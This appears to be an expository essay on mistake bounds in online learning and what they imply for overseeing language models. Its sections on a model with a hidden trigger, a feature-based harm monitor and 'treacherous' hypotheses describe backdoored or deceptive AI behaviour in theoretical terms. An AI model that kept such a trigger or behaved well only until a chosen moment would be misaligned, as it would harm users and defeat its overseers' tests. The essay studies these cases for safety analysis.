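Song and Ye's arithmetic problems show how much restricting the possible answers can lower the mistake bound. Arithmetic modulo 113 replaces every result with its remainder after division by 113. There are 12,656 questions of the form "what is a divided by b?" If any answers are possible, an opponent can force a mistake on every question. If the learner knows that the answers come from addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113, the class has only four hypotheses, and the halving algorithm makes at most two mistakes. The network can be the same in both cases, but the bound of two mistakes applies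 only if the target is one of those four operations.

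## Can few mistakes suffice even when the hypotheses are countless?

Few mistakes can suffice when each one rules out nearly all the remaining hypotheses. A learner need make only one or two mistakes on some infinite classes, but makes infinitely many on others that look equally simple. Some proven mistake bounds for neural networks depend on how clear-cut the units' decisions are, rather than on the number of parameters. For deep networks, these bounds are vacuous unless those decisions are extremely clear-cut.

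### Mistake trees

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. Littlestone showed how to find it by drawing the opponent's strategy as a tree. Each question in the tree has one branch for "yes" and one for "no". Whatever the learner predicts, the opponent declares the other answer correct and follows that branch to the next question. The opponent's answers must all agree with some hypothesis in the class, so every path down the tree needs a hypothesis that gives all the answers along it. If every path has d questions, the opponent can force d mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which such a tree exists.

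A tree with d questions on every path has 2ᵈ paths. No hypothesis can fit two of them, because any two paths split at some question and follow different answers to it. The class therefore has at least 2ᵈ hypotheses, so d cannot exceed log₂|H|.

The learner can always limit itself to at most d mistakes. For each possible answer, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the hypotheses that would remain, and it predicts the answer with the higher dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because the opponent could then join their trees under the current question to make a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore leaves the learner with a group of lower dimension.

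This learner sometimes makes fewer mistakes than the majority vote. In one of Littlestone's examples, five of nine hypotheses give "no" for the first question and four give "yes". The four differ on two further questions in every possible way, so they could lead to two more mistakes, whereas the five could lead to only one. The halving algorithm predicts "no" because most hypotheses do, and it can make three mistakes, while the optimal learner predicts "yes" and never makes more than two.

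### Exceptions and thresholds

A learner makes at most one mistake on Littlestone's class of hypotheses that each output "yes" for exactly one question. The same is true for any known rule with one unknown exception, because the first mistake identifies the exception. Any input could be the exception, so there are as many hypotheses as inputs, but the Littlestone dimension is still 1. For example, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ prompts of 1,000 tokens. With one hypothesis per prompt, the logarithmic bound is about 17,200 mistakes, but the learner makes at most one.

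If there are at most k exceptions, the learner memorises each one after finding it and so makes at most k mistakes. The opponent can force all k mistakes by choosing k different inputs and declaring each an exception.

*Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) gives a more general bound for a class of dimension d whose best hypothesis is wrong on up to k inputs. A learner can keep its mistakes to at most (d + 1)(k + 1) − 1 by starting afresh after every d + 1 mistakes. It would have made at most d mistakes since the last restart if the best hypothesis had been right on every input in that period, so the hypothesis must have been wrong on at least one. There can therefore be at most k restarts, followed by a final run with at most d mistakes. If the main rule is known, d is 0 and the bound is k again.

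Threshold rules, by contrast, can have infinite Littlestone dimension, even though a single number describes each one. A threshold rule answers "yes" to every number above some cut-off and "no" to the rest. Suppose the cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The opponent first asks about 0.5 and declares the prediction wrong. The cut-off must then lie in one half of the interval, so the opponent asks about the midpoint of that half and again declares the prediction wrong. The opponent can repeat this forever, forcing a mistake each time.

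Rounding makes the dimension finite. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, cite a proof that learning a class of n thresholds takes exactly log₂ n mistakes, rounded down. They also found the exact number for intervals, where the answer is "yes" between two cut-offs.

| Class | log₂ of the number of hypotheses | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One exception among 1,000-token prompts | 17,200 | 1 |
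| Up to ten exceptions among 1,000-token prompts | 172,000 | 10 |
| Threshold on a scale with 65,536 values (16 bits) | 16 | 16 |
| Interval on the same scale | 31 | 30 |
| Threshold on a continuous line | Infinite | Infinite |

Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, relate this contrast to the difference between equations and inequalities. Classes described by simple equations have a finite dimension even when they contain infinitely many hypotheses. For example, a learner looking for a hidden straight line in a plane can answer "not on the line" until two mistakes have revealed two points, which determine the line. Classes described by inequalities, such as "above the line", can have an infinite dimension. Threshold units in a neural network compute inequalities, so we can't expect networks to be as easy to learn as the infinite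 classes with a finite dimension.

### A model with a hidden trigger

The class with one exception describes a model that behaves well on every prompt except one, its trigger. Suppose the overseers know that a trigger exists but not which prompt it is. If they predict good behaviour until a harmful reply reveals the trigger, they are wrong at most once. The astronomical number of possible triggers doesn't affect this bound.

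However, the one mistake is the harmful reply itself. A bound of one offers no protection if a single harmful reply is a disaster, though it would be excellent if mistakes were as minor as a misfiled email. The overseers also can't expect to find the trigger by testing, because a billion random tests a second for a year would cover only about 3 × 10¹⁶ of the 10⁵¹⁷⁶ prompts. Preventing even the first mistake is a different problem, with its own tradeoffs.

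A short phrase that works inside any prompt would be a more practical trigger. There are about 7.6 × 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, and the logarithm of that number is 86. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most 996 of them, so after the first harmful reply, the overseers need to consider only those. The halving algorithm then makes at most nine more mistakes, some of which could also be harmful. The overseers could instead block every prompt that contains any of the remaining phrases and test each blocked prompt in isolation. That would prevent further harm, but they might block up to 995 harmless prompts before they identified the trigger.

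If a model has k unrelated triggers, the bound allows k harmful replies. Each repair prevents only the failure that prompted it, so repairing the model amounts to keeping a list of known failures. The repairs end quickly only if k is small, and the overseers would need some other source to know whether it is.

### Judging long answers by their last token

A language model writes one token at a time and adds each token to the text from which it predicts the next. This can cause a learner to make more mistakes before it finds a single exception. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) studied a learner that must predict the last of M tokens, as when a model reasons at length before giving a yes/no answer.

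In one construction, each hypothesis differs from a common rule on only one string, its trigger, so the class has dimension 1 for predicting the next token. But a different token changes the text, so later tokens can differ too. Here the altered text makes the hypothesis write out the number of its own trigger in binary, and the prompt determines which digit comes last. A learner that sees only the last token therefore learns one digit at a time, and its mistakes can grow in proportion to log M. A learner that sees every token need never make more mistakes than the dimension of the next-token class, however long the answer is.

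A factor of log M is tolerable for ordinary answer lengths, since log₂ M is about 10 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. Randomness can add far more mistakes, and language models often select tokens partly at random. Doron-Arad and colleagues give an example with two possible generators. A learner that predicts the next token directly makes only a constant number more mistakes than someone who knows the right generator. If it sees only the last of M tokens, the excess can grow like 2ᴹ. So even a class of two hypotheses can be hard to learn when each observation reveals very little about which one is right.

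### How a margin limits mistakes

A threshold unit with d binary inputs is a many-input version of the threshold on a line. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that an opponent can force a learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d² on such units. This matches the count by Baldi and Vershynin, who found that a unit has a capacity of at most d² bits. No learner can therefore improve much on the mistake bound that comes from counting the functions. With thousands of inputs, a learner could make millions of mistakes on a single unit.

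On the continuous line, the opponent kept forcing mistakes by choosing inputs ever closer to the cut-off. A margin prevents this. Suppose the inputs are points within distance 1 of the origin, and a flat boundary through the origin separates the "yes" points from the "no" points. The margin γ is the distance from the boundary to the closest input the learner will ever receive.

The perceptron, an algorithm from 1958, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes on such inputs. It keeps a list of weights w, all initially zero, and answers "yes" to an input x if w · x (the sum of each weight times the matching coordinate) is at least zero. After a mistake, it adds x to w if the right answer was "yes" and subtracts x if it was "no".

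The proof compares two measures of w. Let u be the arrow of length 1 that points straight from the true boundary into the "yes" side. Each mistake raises w · u by at least γ, because every input is at least γ from the boundary. It also raises the squared length of w by at most 1, because w was pointing to the wrong side of the input. After M mistakes, w · u is therefore at least Mγ, while the length of w is at most √M. Since w · u can't exceed the length of w,

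Mγ ≤ √M, so M ≤ 1/γ².

A margin of 0.1 gives at most 100 mistakes, and a margin of 0.01 gives at most 10,000. These bounds are the same whether the input has ten coordinates or a billion.

The weakness of this guarantee is that the margin depends on the inputs as well as the rule. One input very close to the boundary makes γ tiny and the bound huge. People who attack AI systems have good reason to look for borderline cases, so a wide margin on past inputs doesn't ensure a small mistake bound on future ones.

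### Ten relevant features among a billion

A rule can also be easy to learn because most of the available information is irrelevant to it. Suppose a monitor checks each message for a billion features and should raise an alarm if any of ten dangerous features is present, but nobody knows which ten. There are C(10⁹, 10), or about 2.8 × 10⁸³, possible rules, one for each way to choose ten features from a billion. The base-2 logarithm of this number is only about 277, so the halving algorithm makes at most 277 mistakes. According to Littlestone's lower bound, an opponent can force at least 260.

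No computer could take a vote among 10⁸³ rules, but Littlestone's Winnow algorithm comes close to this bound with just one weight per feature:

- Every weight starts at 1. Winnow raises an alarm if the weights of the features in the message add up to more than 500 million, half the number of features.
- If Winnow misses an alarm, it doubles the weights of all the features in that message.
- If it raises a false alarm, it sets those weights to zero. This is safe because a harmless message can't contain any of the ten dangerous features.

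Each missed alarm doubles the weight of at least one dangerous feature. Winnow never doubles a weight above 500 million, so it can double the weight of each of the ten dangerous features at most 29 times, which limits it to at most 290 missed alarms. Each false alarm removes more than 500 million from the total weight. The total starts at a billion and rises by at most 500 million with each missed alarm, so Winnow can raise at most 292 false alarms. It therefore makes at most 582 mistakes, roughly twice the optimum.

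The perceptron does much worse on this problem. Kivinen and Warmuth (1995) proved in *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow* that an opponent can force it to make N − k + 1 mistakes when k of N features are relevant, or nearly a billion in this example. The perceptron corrects its weights by adding and subtracting, which gives it no preference for rules with few relevant features. Winnow multiplies its weights, so the relevant ones soon dominate. In their experiments, the perceptron's mistakes grew almost in proportion to N even on simple random data, but it did better than Winnow when most features were relevant and each input contained few of them.

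How a learner corrects itself can therefore matter as much as the size of the class. Kivinen and Warmuth note that gradient descent for linear prediction, a simple relative of the method that trains neural networks, also makes additive corrections. So we can't apply Winnow's bound to large networks just because the right rule is sparse, though these networks may not share the perceptron's weakness, because they can build new features during training. Winnow also needs a list of features that includes the relevant ones, and nobody has such a list for "harmful reply".

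### Mistake bounds for whole networks

Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, extended the idea of a margin from single units to networks. They studied sign networks, in which each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of its boundary the input falls on. The networks can have any number of units, and their inputs have d coordinates and lie within distance 1 of the origin.

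The boundaries in the first layer cut the input space into regions. Later layers receive only the first layer's +1s and −1s, which are the same throughout a region, so the network gives the same answer to every input in a region. A learner can therefore find the regions first and then learn one answer for each.

The first-layer margin γ₁ is the smallest distance between any input and any of these boundaries. The number of regions that can contain inputs is at most the totally-separable packing number, TS(d, γ₁). This is the largest number of points that fit in the input space if, for every two of them, some flat boundary runs between them and stays at least γ₁ away from all the points. Daniely and colleagues proved that a learner needs to make at most TS(d, γ₁)/γ₁² mistakes, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that for some networks an opponent can force about TS(d, γ₁) mistakes.

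This number can be enormous even when the margin is wide. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, points with 100 coordinates that are each either 0.1 or −0.1, and every such point is exactly 1 from the origin. If two points differ in some coordinate, the boundary where that coordinate is zero separates them, and it is 0.1 away from every point. One hundred units in the first layer can distinguish all the points, and the later layers can assign any answers to them, so the opponent can declare about 10³⁰ predictions wrong in a row. For a single unit with the same margin, the perceptron would make at most 100 mistakes.

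The number of forced mistakes thus grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and a language model represents each token with thousands of coordinates. But a network needs an astronomical number of parameters to assign arbitrary answers to 10³⁰ points. The bound of 122 billion mistakes still holds for a network the size of Qwen2.5-7B, so the margin bound is useful only where it is lower.

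The mistake bound can be lower if the answer depends on only k directions in the input space, even if the learner doesn't know which ones. The bound then falls to about (1.5/γ₁)^(k + 2). With a margin γ₁ of 0.1, this is about 51,000 mistakes for two directions, 171 million for five, and 577 billion for eight. The bound for eight directions is higher than the one from counting Qwen2.5-7B's parameters.

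### Margins in every layer

The last result by Daniely and colleagues removes the input dimension by requiring a margin γ at every unit in every layer. For a network with L hidden layers and Y possible answers, the bound is about

log Y / γ^(4L + 2).

The proof relies on sampling, as an opinion poll does. If a unit's decision is clear, a random sample of about 1/γ⁴ units from those that feed into it will give the same result as all of them, however wide the layer is. Each sampled unit depends on a similar sample from the layer before, so L layers require about 1/γ^(4L) units from the first layer. Learning each of these first-layer units takes about 1/γ² mistakes, as it does for the perceptron.

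The number of possible answers matters little compared with depth, since log₂ Y is only about 17 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The table gives the formula's value for yes/no answers, without the constant and logarithmic factors that the theorem leaves out. The last row uses the depth of GPT-2 XL.

| Hidden layers | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 64 |
| 2 | 10 billion | 1,024 |
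| 3 | 100 trillion | 16,384 |
| 5 | 10²² | 4.2 million |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 4.4 trillion |
| 48 | 10¹⁹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵⁸ |

At a margin of 0.1, three layers are enough to make this bound worse than the bound of 122 billion from counting Qwen2.5-7B's parameters. With 48 layers, the bound would fall below the 150,000 preference pairs used for Qwen2.5 only if every margin were above about 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

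Daniely and colleagues leave open whether the mistake bound must grow exponentially with the depth L. Their lower bound for networks with margins everywhere is on the order of 1/γ² when the input has enough coordinates, which is only 100 for a margin of 0.1. A better proof could therefore greatly lower the figures in the table. A practical algorithm would still be needed, because theirs takes a vote among more than (1/γ)^(1/γ) candidate predictors even in the most favourable case. That is 10 billion for a margin of 0.1 and 10²⁰⁰ for a margin of 0.01.

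Daniely and colleagues did not measure margins in trained networks, so we can't tell from their work what γ would be for a language model. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models, whose units generally produce a range of values rather than just +1 or −1. It extends to other units only if they match the sign function outside the margin.

Any measurement would have to find the smallest margin, not just the average. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 hidden units, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 307 million unit outputs. If the margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would be about 3 in a billion. Even 1/γ², the perceptron's bound for a single unit, would then be about 10¹⁷. Real margins needn't be spread evenly, but the example shows how strict it is to require a clear margin for every unit on every input.

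### Counting large errors more than small ones

For networks that output numbers, a finite bound is possible without margins. In *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) proved that a learner can be forced to make infinitely many mistakes on just two ReLU units with a single input if every output must be exactly right. But the sum of its squared errors can be kept finite. For k units in one layer with bounded weights, that sum is at most about k², apart from factors that grow slowly with the number of inputs. The learner may keep making errors forever, but only finitely many of them can be larger than any given size.

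The bound grows with depth here too, by a factor of about k for each additional layer of k units, and a matching lower bound holds for inputs with enough coordinates. The approach suits tasks such as estimating a dose or a temperature, where a tiny error does little harm. It helps less when a model must either answer a dangerous request or refuse it, because a small numerical error can still cause the wrong decision.

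## What changes if some hypotheses are given more weight than others?

If a learner weights its hypotheses, the mistake bound depends on the target's share of the weight, not on the number of hypotheses. If the target starts with a sixteenth of the total weight, the learner makes at most four mistakes, even if a trillion other hypotheses share the rest. But only a few hypotheses can start with a large share, so the learner has to favour the right ones in advance. The bound also assumes that all the hypotheses vote, whereas developers normally train and run a single network.

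### Voting by weight

The prior weight of a hypothesis, P(h), is the share of belief the learner gives it before seeing any evidence. These weights add up to at most 1. The weighted halving algorithm predicts the answer whose supporting hypotheses have the most total weight, then discards every hypothesis that turns out to be wrong.

The proof barely changes. The total weight starts at 1 or less. When the learner makes a mistake, the hypotheses that gave the right answer have at most half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards the rest. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most 1/2ᴹ. The target, h*, never gives a wrong answer, so it keeps its weight and the total never falls below P(h*). Hence P(h*) ≤ 1/2ᴹ, which rearranges to

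M ≤ log₂(1/P(h*)).

If every hypothesis has the same weight, 1/|H|, this is the ordinary bound of log₂|H|.

Suppose there are a million hypotheses, and the learner gives one of them a weight of 1/16 and divides the other 15/16 equally. If the favoured hypothesis is the target, four mistakes reduce the total weight from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and then 1/16, leaving only the target. With equal weights, the bound would be 19 mistakes. If the target is one of the other 999,999 hypotheses, its weight is about 1 in 1,067,000 and the bound is 20. Favouring one hypothesis therefore lowers the bound by 15 if that hypothesis is the target and raises it by one if it isn't.

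Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, treat this procedure as a special case of a more forgiving one, which reduces the weight of a wrong hypothesis instead of discarding it. This helps when some of the corrections are themselves wrong, because a single bad label can't eliminate the target. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses a version that halves the weight. At least half of the total weight is behind each mistaken prediction, so each mistake leaves at most three quarters of the total. If the target disagrees with m of the labels, its weight is still at least P(h*)/2ᵐ, which gives

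M ≤ 2.41 × (log₂(1/P(h*)) + m).

With a weight of 1/16 and two wrong labels, the learner makes at most 14 mistakes.

### Weights as description lengths

One way to choose weights is to fix a code that gives each hypothesis its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. The description length of a hypothesis is the length of its string. If a hypothesis with a description length of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the weights add up to at most 1, and the bound becomes

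M ≤ the description length of the target.

Poland and Hutter point out in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that the conversion also works in reverse. For any set of weights, there is a code that describes each hypothesis h in log₂(1/P(h)) bits, rounded up, so giving a hypothesis more weight is equivalent to giving it a shorter description.

A code that stores each parameter of Qwen2.5-7B in 16 bits gives every hypothesis a description length of 122 billion bits. A different code could describe some networks in far fewer bits. For the bound to fall below the 150,000 preference pairs used to train Qwen2.5, the code would have to describe the target in fewer than 150,000 bits, or under 19 kilobytes. The full list of parameters takes up 15.2 gigabytes.

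Only a small fraction of hypotheses can have a low mistake bound, however the weights are assigned. At most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−k) or more, and so a bound of k mistakes or fewer, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. For example, at most 16 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/16. For Qwen2.5-7B, at most 2^150,000 parameter settings can have a bound of 150,000 mistakes or fewer. That number has about 45,000 digits, while the number of possible settings has 37 billion digits.

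A better learner can sometimes make fewer mistakes than the weighted bound allows, but it still makes many on most targets. Suppose a test has 20 yes/no questions in a fixed order, and any of the 1,048,576 possible answer sheets could be the right one. For a given learner, each pattern of right and wrong predictions corresponds to exactly one answer sheet. Only 6,196 patterns have four mistakes or fewer, so any learner does that well on just 0.6 per cent of the sheets. Its average over all the sheets is ten mistakes. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* cites a similar counting argument showing that for most targets the number of errors must grow in proportion to the description length.

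A small hypothesis class is an extreme case of weighting. If the learner gives 16 hypotheses a weight of 1/16 each and all others zero, it makes at most four mistakes when the target is among those 16, but there is no bound otherwise.

A learner can avoid this risk by dividing half of the weight among the 16 favoured hypotheses and spreading the other half equally over every parameter setting of Qwen2.5-7B. The bound is then five mistakes for a target on the list, and 122 billion plus one for any other target. Each bound is only one mistake higher than if the learner had put all the weight on the list or spread it all equally over every setting. Overseers wouldn't know at first which bound applied, but a sixth mistake would prove that the target was not on the list.

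### Infinite classes with a bound for each target

Weights can also be assigned to an infinite list of hypotheses. If the hypothesis in position i has a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. If the target is in position 1,000, the learner then makes at most 19 mistakes. Every target has a finite bound, although no single bound holds for all of them.

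Unequal weights make some threshold rules learnable even though their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Suppose the cut-off is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the learner lists the possibilities as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. A cut-off of 3/4 is fifth on the list, so its weight is 1/30 and the learner makes at most four mistakes. The opponent has to choose the cut-off before the first round. If it could keep switching to other fractions that fit its past answers, it could keep moving down the list and force mistakes forever.

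Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, showed that a class allows a finite bound for each target exactly when it can be divided into a numbered list of smaller classes, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. The list may be infinite, and so may each class on it. Thresholds at fractions meet this condition, because each threshold can be a class of its own. The condition fails for thresholds at arbitrary real numbers, where no learner can be sure of making only finitely many mistakes, even if the inputs are random.

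Lu's learner runs the best possible learner for each class on the list and, in each round, follows the one with the lowest score. A learner's score is its class's position on the list plus the number of mistakes it has made so far. Suppose the target is in class k, which has dimension d. The learner for that class never scores more than d + k, so Lu's learner never follows one with a higher score. It therefore follows at most d + k different learners and makes at most about d + k mistakes with each, or about (d + k)² in total.

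The condition is also necessary. If some learner has a finite bound for each target, we can group the targets by their bounds. The same learner makes at most n mistakes on every target in group n, so each group has a finite Littlestone dimension.

For a target in the fifth class, with dimension d = 3, Lu's formula gives a bound of 64 mistakes. Combining the same learners by weighted vote lowers the bound to 19 if the learner for class k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). Each learner can then be treated as a hypothesis that makes up to d errors, so the formula for wrong labels applies.

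Some classes have an even weaker guarantee. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) answers a question Lu left open about learners that make only finitely many mistakes. It describes a class on which a learner can always stop making mistakes eventually, but no learner can have a mistake bound that depends on the target alone. Overseers could not plan around such a guarantee, because even someone who knew the target couldn't say how many mistakes to expect.

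### Solomonoff's bound for probabilities

The weighted vote also has a version for hypotheses that give probabilities, as language models do for each possible next token. The learner predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. After each round, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the answer that occurred, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The combined predictor is called a Bayes mixture.

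The bound holds because the mixture gives a whole sequence of answers at least w times the probability that any one hypothesis gives it, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. If we measure total loss as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to the whole sequence of right answers, the mixture's loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂(1/w) bits.

The halving algorithm's mistake bound assumes that some parameter setting predicts every token correctly, which no setting can do in pretraining. A mixture of settings doesn't need this assumption. If the mixture gives equal weight to every setting of Qwen2.5-7B, its total loss over 18 trillion tokens is at most 122 billion bits more than that of the best setting, or 0.007 bits per token, even though the best setting is often wrong.

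Suppose the target has weight w and gives probability 1 to the right answer in every round. Let p be the probability that the mixture gives to the right answer in a round. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the sum of 1 − p over all rounds is at most ln(1/w), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is because 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), and the sum of ln(1/p) is at most ln(1/w). For a weight of 1/16, the total of 1 − p is at most 2.8.

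When the answers are partly random, the mixture can at best match their true probabilities. Poland and Hutter give a bound on its error that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. The expected total of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. If w is 1/16, the mixture's probability for a given answer will be off by more than 0.1 in at most 277 rounds on average.

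Solomonoff used all the computer programs that can generate sequences as hypotheses. Each has a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the resulting bound as K × ln 2 for a target without randomness, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. No computer can calculate this weighted mixture of programs exactly, so it serves as an ideal for comparison.

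The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If a translator between two languages takes c bits, any program in one language has an equivalent in the other that is at most c bits longer. Switching languages therefore changes the bound by at most a constant, whatever the target.

The choice of description language matters more when the bound is small. A 10,000-bit translator between languages is negligible next to a bound of billions, but far larger than a bound of 100. Someone can also design a language that gives any chosen target a one-bit name. A short description is therefore evidence of a low bound only if nobody tailored the language to the target after learning what it was.

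### Equal weights on parameters favour some behaviours

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, applies Solomonoff's reasoning to neural networks. SLT stands for singular learning theory, and AIT stands for algorithmic information theory. Bushnaq's learner gives equal weight to every parameter setting within a fixed range. For each yes/no question, every setting gives a probability for each answer, and the learner averages these probabilities.

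The derivation has four steps:

1. Choose any parameter setting as a reference, such as one that predicts well.
2. Find all the settings that closely match the reference on every possible input. "Closely" means that the base-2 logarithms of their probabilities differ by at most a tolerance ε. Write the share of the total volume that these settings occupy as 2^(−C).
3. After N rounds, each of these settings has given the observed answers a probability of at least 2^(−Nε) times the reference's probability. Together they make up 2^(−C) of the average, so the learner's probability is at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times the reference's.
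4. Take logarithms. The learner's total loss is at most C + Nε plus the reference's loss.

For example, suppose C is 1,000 bits for a tolerance of 0.001. Over a million rounds, the learner loses at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits more than the reference. The learner makes a mistake only when it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit on each mistake. If the reference loses 100 bits in total, the learner therefore makes at most 2,100 mistakes. A smaller tolerance would reduce Nε but raise C, because fewer settings would match the reference closely enough.

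The derivation of Bushnaq's bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. The bound therefore still applies when a model is used in unfamiliar situations after release, and it would hold even if an opponent picked the inputs. Standard results in singular learning theory don't cover these cases because they assume that training and future inputs are independent samples from the same source.

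The drawback is that the settings in the group must match the reference on every input, not just on average over the training data. This condition is stricter, so the group has less volume and C is higher. We can lower C by excluding inputs that we are sure will never occur, but the bound then doesn't cover them.

Equal weights on parameter settings can produce very unequal weights on functions. Some functions stay the same whatever values many of the parameters take. In a 16-bit network, each such free parameter multiplies the number of settings that compute the function by 65,536, which lowers the function's mistake bound by 16. If the target function depended on specific values for only 9,000 of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters and all the others were free, its bound would be 144,000 mistakes instead of 122 billion.

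However, a parameter is free only if its value never affects any answer, which usually requires particular values for other parameters.

Bushnaq leaves open how closely a network's weighting resembles Solomonoff's, and states two conjectures:

- A learner that averages over programs can predict about as well as one that averages over networks, at an extra cost of roughly the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture as a program.
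- A learner that averages over networks can predict about as well as one that averages over programs, at an extra cost of roughly the number of bits needed to build a general-purpose computer inside the network.

If the second conjecture held with a small overhead, any behaviour that a short and fast program can produce would have a low mistake bound for a network. Bushnaq expects something like the first conjecture to be true, but thinks the second is false for architectures in general, since some can't simulate a computer. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, because they can simulate one. Bushnaq had trouble proving this because it is hard to keep the unused parameters from interfering with the simulated computer. The attempts gave a bound that multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than 1, instead of only adding a constant.

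Even with a proof, researchers would still need to find C for a real network and a real target. Bushnaq asks whether the sampling methods they already use in singular learning theory could estimate C.

### Running only the top-ranked hypothesis

All these logarithmic bounds depend on combining the hypotheses. A learner that uses only the highest-weighted hypothesis not yet refuted can make exponentially more mistakes, because each mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis, as with the simple learner whose bound is |H| − 1. At most 1/P(h*) hypotheses, including the target h*, can have at least as much weight as the target, so this learner can make up to 1/P(h*) − 1 mistakes.

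An example adapted from Poland and Hutter shows that this can happen. Sixteen hypotheses have equal weight, and the right answer is always "yes". The target always predicts "yes". The others are numbered 1 to 15, and hypothesis n predicts "yes" before round n and "no" from then on. If ties in the ranking go to the lowest-numbered remaining hypothesis, the learner follows each of the 15 in the round when it first goes wrong, and makes 15 mistakes. In a full vote, 15 of the 16 hypotheses say "yes" in round 1, 14 of the remaining 15 do in round 2, and so on, so the only possible mistake is in round 15, when the vote is tied.

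A learner that runs one hypothesis at a time can still have a logarithmic bound on its expected mistakes if it picks the hypothesis at random. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a randomised version of their algorithm that draws a hypothesis in each round with probability proportional to its current weight. If the algorithm discards refuted hypotheses, its chance of a mistake in each round is the share of the weight on hypotheses that predict wrongly, so by Solomonoff's argument the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(1/P(h*)). In the example with 16 hypotheses, the algorithm makes 2.4 mistakes on average.

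| Learner | Target weight 1/16 | Target weight 1 in a million | Target weight 2^(−100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted vote, at most | 4 | 19 | 100 |
| Random survivor, at most on average | 2.8 | 13.8 | 69 |
| Top-ranked survivor, at most | 15 | 999,999 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The average for the random survivor assumes that nobody chooses inputs after seeing which hypothesis the learner drew. People who attack a released model can do this by testing it until they find a prompt on which it fails. If every wrong hypothesis fails on a different prompt, the attackers can refute the wrong hypotheses one at a time, as in the bottom row of the table.

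Ordinary training resembles the bottom row more than the top one. Poland and Hutter observe that training a neural network with a complexity penalty amounts to searching for the single top-ranked hypothesis and using it alone. Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about AI systems that learn by imitating a person, make the same comparison.

The participants disagree about how much the worst case matters, and one calls it "preposterous" for real data. If the next observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses ranked above the target will probably predict something else. Each observation then eliminates many hypotheses, and the number of mistakes stays roughly logarithmic.

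Another replies that this won't last if some of the hypotheses are treacherous, giving the intended answers until a moment that they determine and then giving a harmful answer. Ordinary data can't eliminate such hypotheses before that moment. If the moment is different for each, they behave like the 15 wrong hypotheses in the example. A model's fast early progress in training is therefore weak evidence about whether it will later fail in this way.

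Combining the hypotheses may not be enough for an agent that has to choose actions. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* studies an agent that uses Solomonoff's weights, and proves only that it makes at most on the order of 2ᴷ errors. The agent compares different actions' chances of success, which needn't add up to 1, so a failure doesn't necessarily halve the weight. The true maximum may be much lower, since a search for an example with more than about K errors found none.

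### When the vote is only approximate

A single network can behave like a mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from earlier work on models trained to predict sequences from many tasks. Here the tasks are the hypotheses, and the best possible predictor is the Bayes mixture over them, weighted by how often each appears in training. The model should learn within a single prompt, shifting its predictions towards the tasks that fit, without any change to its parameters.

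But real models only approximate the ideal predictor. Li and Teng measure the gap as η, the expected number of extra bits the model loses over a whole training sequence. For a task with weight w, they prove that the total squared error is at most on the order of

log(1/w) + η/w.

They also show that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case, so even a tiny gap can bring back the dependence on 1/w.

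Suppose a task with yes/no answers has a weight of one in a million, and its sequences begin with an opening found in one in a million training sequences. A faulty model makes ideal predictions everywhere except after this opening, where it guesses at random for the next 10,000 rounds. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the expected loss per sequence rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, which a developer would hardly notice. But someone using the model for that task would see about 5,000 mistakes, whereas the exact mixture would make at most 19.

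This failure barely affects performance averaged over all the tasks. Li and Teng prove that the average squared error rises by at most η × ln 2, which is 0.007 in the example. A model can therefore have excellent average results and still lack a useful mistake bound for a rare task.

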